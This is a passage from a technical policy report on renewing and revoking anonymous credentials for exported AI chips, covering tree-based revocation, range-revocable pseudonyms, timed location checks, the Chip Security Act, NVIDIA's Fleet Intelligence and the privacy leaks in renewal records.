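To revoke chips 2, 4 and 5, the issuer marks every node on their paths, then publishes an entry for each unmarked node directly below a marked one. Those unmarked nodes are 00, 011 and 11.

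| Chip | Nodes for which it holds keys | Entry it can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | top, 0, 00, 000 | 00 |
| 1 | top, 0, 00, 001 | 00 |
| 2 (revoked) | top, 0, 01, 010 | none |
| 3 | top, 0, 01, 011 | 011 |
| 4 (revoked) | top, 1, 10, 100 | none |
| 5 (revoked) | top, 1, 10, 101 | none |
| 6 | top, 1, 11, 110 | 11 |
| 7 | top, 1, 11, 111 | 11 |

Three entries instead of five is a small saving, but it grows quickly with the size of the tree. With N chips and r revoked ones, where r is no more than half of N, the issuer never needs more than about r·log₂(N/r) entries. The worst case arises when the revoked chips are spread evenly. Each one then spoils a separate subtree of N/r chips, and the issuer has to publish one entry per level to cover the rest of that subtree. For the large fleet the bound is

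10,000 × log₂(4,194,304 / 10,000) = 10,000 × 8.71 ≈ 87,000 entries

The whole update is 2.8 megabytes if each item in it is 32 bytes, the size of a hash-tree key. Methods that treat chips separately need 4,184,304 renewals.

The total also depends on which chips the issuer revokes. Suppose the issuer gives neighbouring numbers to chips that ship together, and a consignment of 1,024 goes missing. If the consignment fills one subtree, the issuer can exclude it with 12 entries, whereas 1,024 scattered chips could require 12,288. An exporter would therefore benefit from numbering its chips by shipment.

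The tree also removes one disadvantage of expiry, because the update grows mainly with the number of bad chips, as a revocation list does. But verifiers never need to see the update. Each chip picks out the one entry it can use, and the verifier checks a proof for the current epoch as before.

### Making the update smaller

Trees of this kind are older than identity-based encryption. Aiello, Lodha and Ostrovsky applied one to Micali's hash chains by giving a chain to each group of users as well as to each individual. A user's certificate must then contain the end value of every chain whose group includes that user. That is log₂N values, or 22 for the large fleet.

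Blömer and May studied the trade-off between the size of the update and the length of the certificate. Their second scheme divides each node into c branches instead of two and lets a single entry cover several neighbouring branches. According to their formulas, using sixteen branches lowers the bound for the large fleet from 87,000 entries to about 65,000, but raises the number of values in each certificate from 22 to roughly 800. This saves about a quarter of a 2.8-megabyte download, which hardly justifies the longer certificate. They also prove that no scheme of this type can do much better.

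*Revocable Hierarchical Identity-Based Encryption from Multilinear Maps* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2016) treats growth with the number of revoked users as an inherent limit of tree methods. It avoids this growth with multilinear maps, which extend the pairing to more than two points, but cryptographers have yet to find a multilinear map that is both practical and widely trusted. Lee's *Anonymous Revocable Identity-Based Encryption Supporting Anonymous Revocation* addresses privacy rather than space, presenting a scheme whose public update does not show which users the authority has revoked.

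### From encryption to credentials

Boldyreva and colleagues' scheme lets a user decrypt messages, but it was not designed to let a chip prove anything anonymously. Locked credentials are one way to add anonymous proofs, since the chip can use the tree to unlock an ordinary BBS credential. Alternatively, the chip can prove that it holds two signatures, which Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente mention as a fallback for credentials that can't be updated. One signature is permanent and contains the chip's hidden secret and an identifier. The other contains the same identifier and the current period, and the issuer replaces it every period. The chip proves that both signatures are genuine and that their identifiers match, without revealing the identifier.

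To combine this with the tree, the identifier only has to be a node. At enrolment, the chip would receive a permanent signature for each of the 23 nodes on its path, taking 1.8 kilobytes in total. Each week the issuer would sign the epoch number together with each node in the cover, and publish the signatures. The chip would then prove that one of its permanent signatures and one of the week's public signatures are for the same node, without revealing which node. A refused chip could read all the public signatures, but none would be for a node on its path. It couldn't use another chip's permanent signature either, because that signature contains the other chip's secret.

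Each entry would be an 80-byte signature, so the weekly update would grow to 7 megabytes. At every check, the chip would also have to prove that it holds two signatures, which takes about twice as much computation as proving that it holds one. The chip has to hide the node because a node low in the tree may cover only one or two chips.

An exporter with 10,000 chips has little need for the tree. Its full page of individual updates is under a megabyte, and even 10,000 live renewal exchanges a week are easy to handle. The tree becomes worthwhile with millions of chips, or when updates must be sent over a slow one-way link.

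### Revoking inside an epoch

All these methods leave a revoked chip with a working credential until the epoch ends. An issuer that can't accept the delay can add a list of recent revocations for verifiers to consult. The list stays short because it only has to include revoked chips whose credentials haven't expired yet.

Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente suggest combining short validity periods with an accumulator for urgent revocations on the Belgian identity card. Belgium was revoking about 375,000 cards a year. With an accumulator alone, a person who seldom used the card would have to process a long series of changes before each use, which took ten minutes in one published estimate. With validity periods of a day, the person would have only about 1,000 changes to process. A passport officer could require the accumulator check, while a less demanding verifier could skip it and spare the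 holder the heavier proof.

Early revocation can also damage privacy. Suppose a chip uses a different pseudonym for each customer, and the issuer revokes the chip by publishing all its pseudonyms. Customers can then search their old records to find which past checks came from the same chip. Some earlier systems assigned each pseudonym to a short time slot and revoked only the pseudonyms for future slots. But short slots require a huge number of pseudonyms, while long ones either leave the revoked user active for longer or expose everything that user did in the current slot.

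Correia, Correia and Rodrigues (2023), in *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge*, removed most of this conflict. They designed their system, EDGAR, for connected vehicles. A server called the pseudonym manager gives each vehicle a supply of pseudonyms for each epoch, which might be a day. Each pseudonym can be used once, at any time in the epoch. A driver who makes two stops a day needs two pseudonyms, while an older scheme with five-minute slots would require 288.

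The method again uses a binary tree, but its leaves are time slots instead of vehicles. For example, a one-hour epoch might have four fifteen-minute slots. Its tree has a top node for the hour, two nodes for the half hours and four leaves for the quarters. To use a pseudonym in the first quarter, the vehicle signs with the pseudonym's private key the labels of that quarter, the first half and the top node. Correia and colleagues call these signatures latchkeys. The verifier checks all three, then confirms that none is on the revocation list.

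If the administrator revokes the vehicle from the start of the second quarter, the manager lists two latchkeys for each pseudonym, one for the second quarter and one for the second half. Any later use must include one of these listed latchkeys, so it will fail. A use in the first quarter involved neither, so nobody can connect it with the list. The number of latchkeys grows with the logarithm of the number of slots, so slots of a minute or even a second are practical.

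The manager stores the list in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses an item on the list but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Correia and colleagues calculate its size for 250 million vehicles, roughly the number in the United States, assuming ten pseudonyms per vehicle per day and the revocation of one pseudonym in 10,000 each year. With ten-minute slots, the filter takes 9 kilobytes and wrongly rejects about six in every 1,000 valid uses. With one-minute slots, it takes 13 kilobytes. A wrongly rejected vehicle tries again with another pseudonym, so a few spares make the problem negligible.

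They tested a prototype on a small Intel desktop computer. Checking a use took 0.5 to 3.5 milliseconds, depending on the depth of the tree. The slowest case had 32 levels, enough for one-second slots over 70 years. They also compared EDGAR with an earlier scheme that ties pseudonyms to slots, by replaying the movements of taxis in Porto and changing pseudonyms at every crossroads. The busiest taxis needed 692 pseudonyms a day. One taxi passed twelve crossroads in one minute, so with one-minute slots the earlier scheme had to provide twelve pseudonyms for every minute of the day. The table gives the size of the revocation filter in three settings.

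| Epoch and slot | Earlier scheme | EDGAR |
|---|---|---|
| One day, one minute | 35 KB | 15 KB |
| One year, one minute | 508 MB | 51 MB |
| One year, one second | about 2,500 MB | about 64 MB |

With only a few long slots per epoch, the earlier scheme was slightly better, because the tree then added more than it saved.

EDGAR also lets vehicles collect pseudonyms for the next epoch during the current one, to prevent a rush at the start of each epoch. With expiry alone, this would lengthen the exposure window, because a vehicle revoked late in one epoch might already hold everything it needs for the next. EDGAR therefore keeps one filter for the current epoch and another for the next, and refuses to issue anything for the epoch after that.

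Every server that can issue pseudonyms has to enforce that refusal, including one that was offline when the revocation was sent. Suppose there are ten servers and up to three may fail. The system sends each revocation to at least four servers. At the start of an epoch, every server waits for the revocation lists of at least seven servers before it issues pseudonyms for the next epoch. Four and seven add up to more than ten, so at least one of the seven lists must include the revocation. An issuer of chip credentials with servers in several countries could use the same rule.

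### What the hybrid would do for the forty chips

The forty missing chips still had working credentials for four days after the auditor discovered the loss. With range-revocable pseudonyms and one-hour slots, verifiers that fetched the new filter could reject the chips within about an hour of the exporter's decision. This would shorten the exposure window from 20 days to 16.

At twenty checks a day, each chip would hold 140 pseudonyms for the week. Revoking forty chips would put at most 44,800 latchkeys on the current list, and they would fit in a filter of roughly 80 kilobytes. Next week's list would need only 5,600, because one latchkey at the top of the tree revokes a pseudonym for the whole epoch.

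For AI chips, the design has weaknesses that BBS credentials avoid. The manager generates the pseudonyms' private keys and can recreate them all, so it could identify the chip behind any check. Correia and colleagues rely on a secure enclave, a protected area of the server's processor, to stop the manager's operator from doing so. Because the keys are generated outside the chip, the manager would also have to deliver them straight into the chip's security processor, or a chip operator could pass them to a refused chip. Verifiers must also go online regularly to get the filter. An inspector on an isolated network would have to work without it and rely on expiry at the end of the epoch.

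When epochs last a week, saving four days out of twenty seems a small benefit for all this. The case is stronger with monthly epochs, because a chip could otherwise keep its credential for weeks after detection.

### The methods side by side

The figures are for 4,194,304 chips with 10,000 revoked. The last row assumes twenty checks per chip per day and weekly epochs.

| Method | What the issuer produces each epoch | Chip's contact with the issuer | Hides the chip from verifiers |
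|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-issuance | 4.2 million replies, 335 MB | Two-way, every epoch | Yes |
| New epoch number only | 4.2 million public entries, 335 MB | Download only | Yes |
| Hash-chain values | 4.2 million public values, 134 MB | Download only | No |
| Locked credentials with tree keys | Up to 87,000 public keys, 2.8 MB | Download only, until the supply runs out | Yes |
| Public tree update with two signatures | Up to 87,000 public signatures, 7 MB | Download only | Yes, at about twice the cost per check |
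| Range-revocable pseudonyms | 586 million pseudonyms, plus a filter for verifiers | Two-way, every epoch | Yes, if the manager's enclave is secure |

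## Renewal as a checkpoint for exporters and regulators

An issuer that renews credentials every week can set conditions for renewal. It can request evidence from the chip, request records from the operator, or use reports from customs officers and auditors. Getting evidence from the chip requires a live exchange with it, so an issuer that only publishes updates or keys has to rely on the records and reports.

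### Current firmware

The issuer can use the firmware measurements in a chip's attestation report to refuse to renew its credential if someone has rolled the firmware back to a flawed old version, or altered it in a way that might release the credential's secret x. This also gives operators a reason to install security updates.

The issuer has to allow time for those updates. If a version came out on Friday and the issuer required it by Monday, operators would have to restart thousands of busy chips over a weekend. The issuer might accept the previous version for another four weeks, unless attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

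A smuggled chip with current firmware passes the check, because the measurements don't include its location or owner. Anyone who has extracted the chip's enrolment key can also pass the check by signing whatever measurements the issuer expects.

### A timed reply

Location is harder to prove. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method that uses "landmark servers", trusted machines at known places. A server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay.

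The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds comes from at most 150·t kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of it and can't be in southern China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which would tighten the limit to 400 kilometres if the issuer could be sure that the whole route was fibre.

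The time the chip takes to sign its reply also increases the distance limit. A security processor that needs 20 milliseconds to sign would add 3,000 kilometres, unless the issuer knows the minimum signing time and subtracts it.

Critics argue that smugglers could defeat location checks with proxies or artificial delays, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Those tricks could fool a method that estimates a chip's position from typical delays. They don't help much against an upper limit on distance, because a detour or an added delay can only make the chip look farther away. A proxy next to the landmark server couldn't answer for the chip, since it doesn't have the chip's key. To pass from abroad, a smuggler would need to put a copy of the key near the server or take over the server.

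A slow reply proves little, because an honest chip may be on a congested network. The issuer should therefore try several times and use the fastest reply.

The forty chips that an employee sold in week 12 left the country on a Tuesday. With this check, they would have failed renewal the following Monday if the reseller had taken them beyond the limit. That would have cut the exposure window from 20 days to six, even if no auditor had noticed that the chips were gone. However, a limit of 600 kilometres can cover several countries, so a short trip across a border could go undetected.

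CSIS also points out that many data centres have little or no outside connection and the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply is weak evidence of smuggling. Expiry works fairly well for chips in storage, which go without a credential until someone switches them on and renews it. Chips in use on an isolated network are harder to accommodate, because their operator would need a landmark server on site or permission to substitute an inspection.

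*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the firmware update alone, and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Even the higher estimate is small next to the price of the chips. The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback than the expense, since the issuer learns roughly where each named chip is.

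### Inventories and inspections

An issuer can also require that someone it trusts has recently counted the chips. A physical inspection can reveal missing chips that have stopped communicating and casings that someone has opened to attack the chip.

The inspector doesn't have to see every chip. If she picks 50 serial numbers at random from the issuer's list of 1,000 and asks to see those chips, she has an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 40 missing ones. She should have each chip sign a random number, because a label is easy to move to another machine.

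Inspections miss whatever happens between visits. If the issuer accepts any inspection record less than 90 days old, a chip that is moved the day after an inspection can keep renewing its credential for three months. An operator who knows the date of a visit can also prepare for it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post about a bill now before the United States Congress, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

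### The owner, the licence and the remote user

A chip can't detect who owns it, so evidence of ownership has to come from people and documents. The issuer could require the registered owner to sign a quarterly declaration that it still owns the chips, and could check that the export licence is still in force. These checks would catch a declared sale, a takeover by a company that could not have bought the chips directly, and an expired licence. They would miss an owner who lies, or a shell company whose real controller never appears in the records.

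A chip can pass all these checks while being used by someone who shouldn't have access to it. A data centre can keep its chips in their racks, with current firmware and valid paperwork, and rent them over the internet to a customer who could not legally buy them. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this kind of remote access (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

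An issuer could support such a rule by requiring cloud operators to verify their customers' identities before it renews the operators' chips. CSIS compares this to the identity checks banks must make to prevent illicit finance. The issuer would again be relying on the operator's word, and a customer can hide behind an intermediary as easily as a buyer can.

| Evidence at renewal | What it can catch | What it misses |
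|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements | Old or altered firmware | Smuggled chips with current firmware |
| Timed reply | A chip that has moved beyond the distance limit | Short moves, copied keys near the server, remote users |
| Inventory or inspection | Missing or damaged chips | Moves between visits, remote users |
| Owner's declaration and licence | Declared sales, expired licences | False declarations, shell companies, undisclosed remote users |

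### Two renewals under one key

The issuer keeps a record to limit each chip to one credential per epoch, and that record can also expose a copied key. Suppose a laboratory extracts the enrolment key from a chip in good standing, and a reseller loads it into a counterfeit device. On Monday at nine, the genuine chip requests its credential and sends a signed commitment C. At eleven, the counterfeit sends a different commitment, C′, validly signed with the same key. The issuer now has two requests from that key in an epoch when it should have only one.

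A chip that never received the issuer's reply will resend its request with the same C, and the issuer can safely send the same answer. A chip that crashed and lost its secret x has to make a new commitment, which looks exactly like one from a copy, so a conflict is a reason to investigate but does not prove fraud.

The signatures don't show which device is genuine. If the issuer always grants the first request and refuses the second, the counterfeit can get the renewal by sending its request first. The issuer then refuses the honest operator's chip, and his complaint may be what alerts the issuer to the problem.

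Timed replies can show whether two devices are using the same key. If servers in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt receive replies signed with the same key in the same second, each within 4 milliseconds, one chip cannot have sent both. An inspector can then visit the registered site to check whether the genuine chip is there. But the key is permanent, so unless the designers included a spare, the issuer must either keep trusting a key that someone has copied or stop renewing the genuine chip's credential.

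A copied key causes no conflict if the original chip never renews. The laboratory may have destroyed the chip to get the key, or the owner may be cooperating and keep the chip switched off. The issuer then receives the expected one valid request each week. The copy can keep renewing until an inspector asks for the chip, a timed reply arrives too late, or the owner reports the chip lost.

A genuine chip and a copy using its key could also avoid a conflict by renewing in alternate weeks. The issuer can detect this by including a new random number in each reply and requiring the chip to return it at the next renewal. If the copy renews in week 21, it receives a number that the genuine chip doesn't have. When the genuine chip tries to renew in week 22 with the number from week 20, the mismatch shows that someone else has used its key.

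The record doesn't show what a counterfeiter does with a credential once he has it. If he loads it into many devices, only tags like those Camenisch and colleagues designed would reveal the copies. Where chips only download their renewals, there are no requests to compare, so the tags can't detect copies.

### Who should issue the credentials

The chip's maker has practical advantages in handling renewals, because it put the enrolment keys into the chips and knows which firmware is current. But it earns its money by selling chips, and refusing to renew them upsets customers. In October 2026 NVIDIA described the known diversion of controlled American products as insignificant, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. A company that holds this view is unlikely to look hard for reasons to refuse. It might also wrongly refuse to renew second-hand chips because they compete with its new ones.

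An exporter may be the chip's maker, a server company or a distributor. It knows the buyer and the terms of the licence, and the threat of penalties gives it a reason to take diversion seriously. But it also has a commercial interest in keeping customers happy, and a small distributor may go out of business while the chips it sold are still running.

A regulator doesn't depend on chip sales and can draw on investigators and intelligence reports. But foreign buyers may fear that it will use renewals as leverage in an unrelated dispute. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because they worried about American control through its software. CSIS also describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as short of resources, which could make it hard for BIS to run a service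 that has to work every week.

Several bodies could share the decision to renew. Suppose there are n signers and a credential needs signatures from at least t of them. Then t signers would have to collude to issue an improper credential, and n − t + 1 would have to refuse to block a proper one. If there are three signers and all must agree, any one of them can cut off a chip by refusing. If only two of the three must agree, no single signer can approve a chip or cut it off.

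An exporting government would probably want the power to refuse renewal by itself, while a foreign customer would want to ensure that no government could do so alone. A rule requiring two of three signatures might suit a treaty, with one signature each for the exporting country, the importing country and an international agency. Li and colleagues' scheme could support something similar, because each verifier sets the combined weight of issuers it requires.

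For ordinary export controls, it seems simpler for the maker to run the servers and hold the signing key while the regulator decides which serial numbers to refuse. An independent auditor could compare the regulator's decisions with the maker's renewal records to catch a maker that secretly renews credentials for a good customer's missing chips.

### Grounds, notice and appeal

A regulator has to act deliberately to put a chip on a revocation list. With expiry, a chip can lose its credential because an official refused to renew it, a server broke down or a form went to the wrong office. The operator sees the same failed renewal in each case, so a fair scheme would attach a reason to every refusal and publish the permitted reasons in advance.

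Some grounds for refusing renewal are easy to define and fix, such as old firmware or an expired licence. Suspicion is harder, as with Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data centre company. NPR reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. The department asked NVIDIA for sales records and inspected Megaspeed in person, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025. By June 2025, NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

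A "no sell" list stops new deliveries but doesn't affect chips already installed. An issuer of expiring credentials could have stopped renewing them for those chips, but it would have had to choose whether to act when the investigation opened, after the inspection, or only after a conviction. Acting early limits the harm if the suspicion is right, but it punishes a company that may turn out to be innocent.

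With short epochs, the issuer can warn the operator, renew for one more week and ask for an explanation instead of refusing immediately. This adds at most a week of exposure. If there is strong evidence that the chips are already abroad, the issuer can refuse at once and allow an appeal afterwards. Someone other than the official who refused should hear the appeal. If the issuer is a private company, its contract with the customer has to provide for this appeal process, because the procedures that bind a government agency may not apply.

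### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

None of the measures now in use or before Congress is an anonymous credential scheme. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the closest thing in operation to a regular check on exported AI chips, identifies every chip to NVIDIA.

The company introduced it in 2025 for customers who run large numbers of chips. Each server runs an agent, a small program that sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects information about the server, its chips and their network connections, including temperature, power use and errors. It can't change the server's settings, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

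The service also attests the chips daily or on request by comparing their signed firmware measurements with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the firmware. An issuer would need much the same evidence before renewing a credential.

Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. This is a limitation of the service, since Hopper chips can produce signed reports. Until recently, the H200 was the most advanced chip NVIDIA was selling to China under licence.

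On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use it to verify the location and authenticity of their chips for audits by export officials, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to some of these providers. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, and said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips.

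It is unclear how well this would work against a dishonest operator. The agent runs on the operator's server, and the operator could switch it off. NVIDIA's description of the service explains how a chip uses signatures to prove its integrity, but gives no comparable explanation of how it proves its location. According to Infobae, NVIDIA told Reuters that the tool can show which country a chip is in, but did not say whether it would be useful against smuggling.

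NVIDIA has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. A failed check appears on a dashboard but has no automatic effect on the chip. NVIDIA could give failed checks a consequence by issuing a seven-day credential after each successful check, but this would work only if customers or regulators asked to see the credential.

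### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require checks on exported chips. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill.

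The June text would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips that companies send abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names. The text allows several kinds of mechanism:

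- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted

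An attestation in this list is a company's statement about its inventory and is not signed by the chip. The American company must also show that it has continuous, secure control of the hardware. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a trusted American cloud company might file statements while a new foreign company has to accept timed checks.

An expiring credential could qualify under the last item if the issuer required good evidence of location before renewing it. It would be harder to reconcile with another provision, which lets the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The two could coexist if the government kept the record and commercial verifiers saw only anonymous proofs.

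The duty to report problems became weaker during 2026. In the March text, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. In Huizenga's version, the rule "may include" that requirement. If the Secretary imposes it, companies would first get reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and they would also have to report evidence of tampering. If the Secretary leaves it out, a company could discover a failed check and not tell BIS.

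The June text also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area). These clauses don't ban such features, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Refusing a credential would be compatible with these clauses, because the chip keeps computing. The Act contains no appeal process of its own for an operator whose chip fails a check, and refers instead to procedures in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

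Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The Secretary would have two years to assess them and, if they seemed appropriate, another two years to require them. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, calculates that they might not be required until about four years after the Act passes. The Secretary could also waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, if certain other conditions held.

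By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, had agreed to include it in the final defence package. Her unnamed sources said the bill had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final text, so the law could still differ from the June version. Congress had not yet voted on the package either, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

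### Foster's licence and the industry's objection

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Reuters reported on an earlier version of the idea in 2025, when Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

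Such an operating licence would go beyond what the Chip Security Act directs the government to require. Foster has announced the plan but not published a text, so it is still unknown how long the licences would last and which body would grant them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed even the milder Act, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Trade associations also argued that companies should first validate the technology at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

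There is a good deal of evidence that the basic technology works. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes a prototype that located an H100 by timing its replies. A small team of general software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks with readily available software. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the Act's requirements, though they never put this in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

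NVIDIA's own mandate makes it harder to argue that companies can't track chips at all. The more serious doubt is whether tracking works against opponents who can extract keys or control networks. Neither a prototype on a cooperative operator's machine nor a tool that honest customers install to monitor chip temperatures tests that. CSIS objected that the original bill allowed only six months, while changes to chip designs usually take two to three years. That objection is now much weaker because the June text allows a year, does not direct the Secretary to require new hardware for location checks, and accepts audits as an alternative.

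## What the issuer learns at each renewal

An operator whose chips renew every week gives the issuer a running record of its hardware. A BBS proof hides which chip is showing a credential, but the chip still has to identify itself with its enrolment key to get its next credential.

### What renewal discloses

| What the issuer receives | What it can work out |
|---|---|
| The enrolment key | Which chip is renewing and, from sales records, who bought it |
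| The number of renewals from one buyer's chips | Fleet size and growth |
| The time of each renewal | Restarts and daily routines |
| Missing renewals | Chips that are broken, in storage or offline |
| The network address | Which chips share a site, and when one moves |
| Firmware measurements | How quickly the operator installs updates, and which chips have known flaws |
| Timed replies | Roughly where each chip is |

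Suppose a cloud operator's renewals rise from 1,000 a week to 1,400, and the 400 new ones come from an address in another city. The issuer can infer the existence and size of a second site, perhaps months before the operator announces it. If 300 of the chips then miss three renewals in a row, the operator may have more chips than its customers need. A chip maker acting as issuer could use that information in its next price negotiation with the operator. The firmware records are also sensitive because anyone who stole them would have a list of machines with known security flaws.

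Export officials would want most of this information, but the operator worries about who else gets it. Anonymous proofs stop verifiers from pooling their records to estimate the size of a fleet, but an issuer could reveal it by giving them the renewal log. The log alone would not show which chip served which customer. To find that out, the issuer and a verifier would have to match a particular renewal to a particular proof.

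### Matching a renewal to a proof

The issuer and the customer can't use the disguised signature to link a renewal to a proof, so they have to use other information, the simplest being the timing. Suppose a chip renews only when a customer asks for a proof and the chip has no current credential, and the customer receives the proof fifteen seconds after the chip contacts the issuer. If 4,194,304 chips renew evenly over the week, about seven renew every second, so roughly 100 renewed in those fifteen seconds. If there are only 10,000 chips, one renews about every minute, and the chip that has just renewed is probably the one that answered.

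Each value that a chip reveals narrows down which chip it could be. In the BBS design described earlier, every proof reveals the chip's class. If the issuer has certified only twelve chips of a rare model, a proof for that class must come from one of them. Several common values can be just as revealing together. Sixteen classes of equal size would divide the large fleet into groups of 262,144. If the proof also revealed one of twenty regions, about 13,000 chips would match, and one of four firmware versions would reduce that to about 3,300. Real groups would vary in size, and some would be far smaller. The issuer should therefore sign few values, and the chip should reveal only what the verifier needs. BBS would let a chip hide its class from a customer who only wants to know that the hardware is genuine.

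An expiry date can also help identify a chip. If every credential expired exactly seven days after the issuer signed it, the expiry would reveal the second at which the chip renewed. The table shows how many chips would share an expiry if renewals were spread evenly over a week. These chips form an anonymity set, meaning that an observer can't tell which of them produced a given proof.

| Precision of the expiry | Large fleet (4,194,304 chips) | Small fleet (10,000 chips) |
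|---|---|---|
| Second | 7 | 1 |
| Minute | 416 | 1 |
| Hour | 25,000 | 60 |
| Day | 600,000 | 1,400 |
| Common weekly epoch | 4,194,304 | 10,000 |

These figures assume that the verifier doesn't know where the proof came from. In practice, AI chips sit in data centres, and a cloud customer knows which company it is paying. If that company has 1,000 chips, the anonymity set can't be larger than 1,000, however many chips exist worldwide. An expiry stamped to the day would cut the set to about 140.

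### Repeated observations

One proof may leave thousands of candidates, but a series of proofs can identify a chip if the verifier knows that they all came from the same machine. A customer who rents one server for two months might know this. Suppose the expiry shows the day, and each chip in the large fleet renews on a random day every week. The first proof fits about 600,000 chips in the issuer's log. About a seventh of those, or 86,000, also fit the second week's expiry. Each further week divides the number by about seven again, leaving 250 after five weeks and 5 after seven. After nine weeks, the chip is very probably the only one left.

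If each observation fits a fraction p of N chips, about N·pᵏ chips fit k independent observations. For an operator with 1,000 chips, four weeks would usually be enough.

The calculation assumes that each chip chooses a new day every week. If each chip kept to its own weekday, every later proof would fit the same 600,000 chips as the first. So when the expiry shows the time of renewal, picking a new random time for each renewal is less private than keeping a fixed schedule, even though it sounds more private.

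With a common epoch, every chip has the same expiry, but the issuer can still learn a little from which chips renewed each week. Only a chip that renewed for a given week can produce a proof in that week. If a random 5 per cent of chips miss each renewal, ten weeks of proofs from the same chip would rule out about 40 per cent of the candidates. Narrowing an operator's 1,000 chips to one would take about 135 weeks. If some chips are often offline, the set of candidates shrinks faster for the rest.

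### Common epochs, early renewal and delay

Common epochs remove the most damaging clue, which is timing, but they can cause a rush of renewals. If chips could renew only after an epoch had begun, and all 4,194,304 tried in the first minute, the issuer would receive about 70,000 requests a second. Spreading the renewals over Monday would bring back the timing clue, because a chip that showed its new credential at ten past midnight must have been one of the roughly 29,000 that renewed in the first ten minutes.

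Early renewal, which EDGAR also allows, solves both problems. Each chip fetches the following week's credential at a random time during the current week, and verifiers won't accept it until Monday. The issuer handles seven requests a second, and every good chip has its next credential by midnight on Sunday. The renewal time is then unrelated to restarts or customer requests. Without EDGAR's revocation filters, though, early renewal lengthens the exposure window.

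A random delay before first use gives weaker protection. If chips wait up to a day before using a new credential, a proof made soon after renewal could have come from any of about 600,000 chips. But a waiting chip has no valid credential to present unless its old one is still valid. Repeated observations can also narrow the group, much as they can when the expiry is stamped to the day.

Chips could also fetch several weeks' credentials at once. A chip that fetched four at a time would contact the issuer 13 times a year instead of 52, and the issuer couldn't tell which weeks the chip was switched on. But the issuer would also check the chip's firmware and location only 13 times a year, and a refusal would take longer to have an effect.

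Instead of relying on common epochs, a chip could hide its credential's expiry and prove only that it lies in the future. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) describes a similar proof for age, which shows that someone is over 18 without revealing their date of birth. With the expiry hidden, credentials could start and end at any time without identifying the chip, but every chip would have to compute a more complicated proof and every verifier would have to check it.

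### Relays

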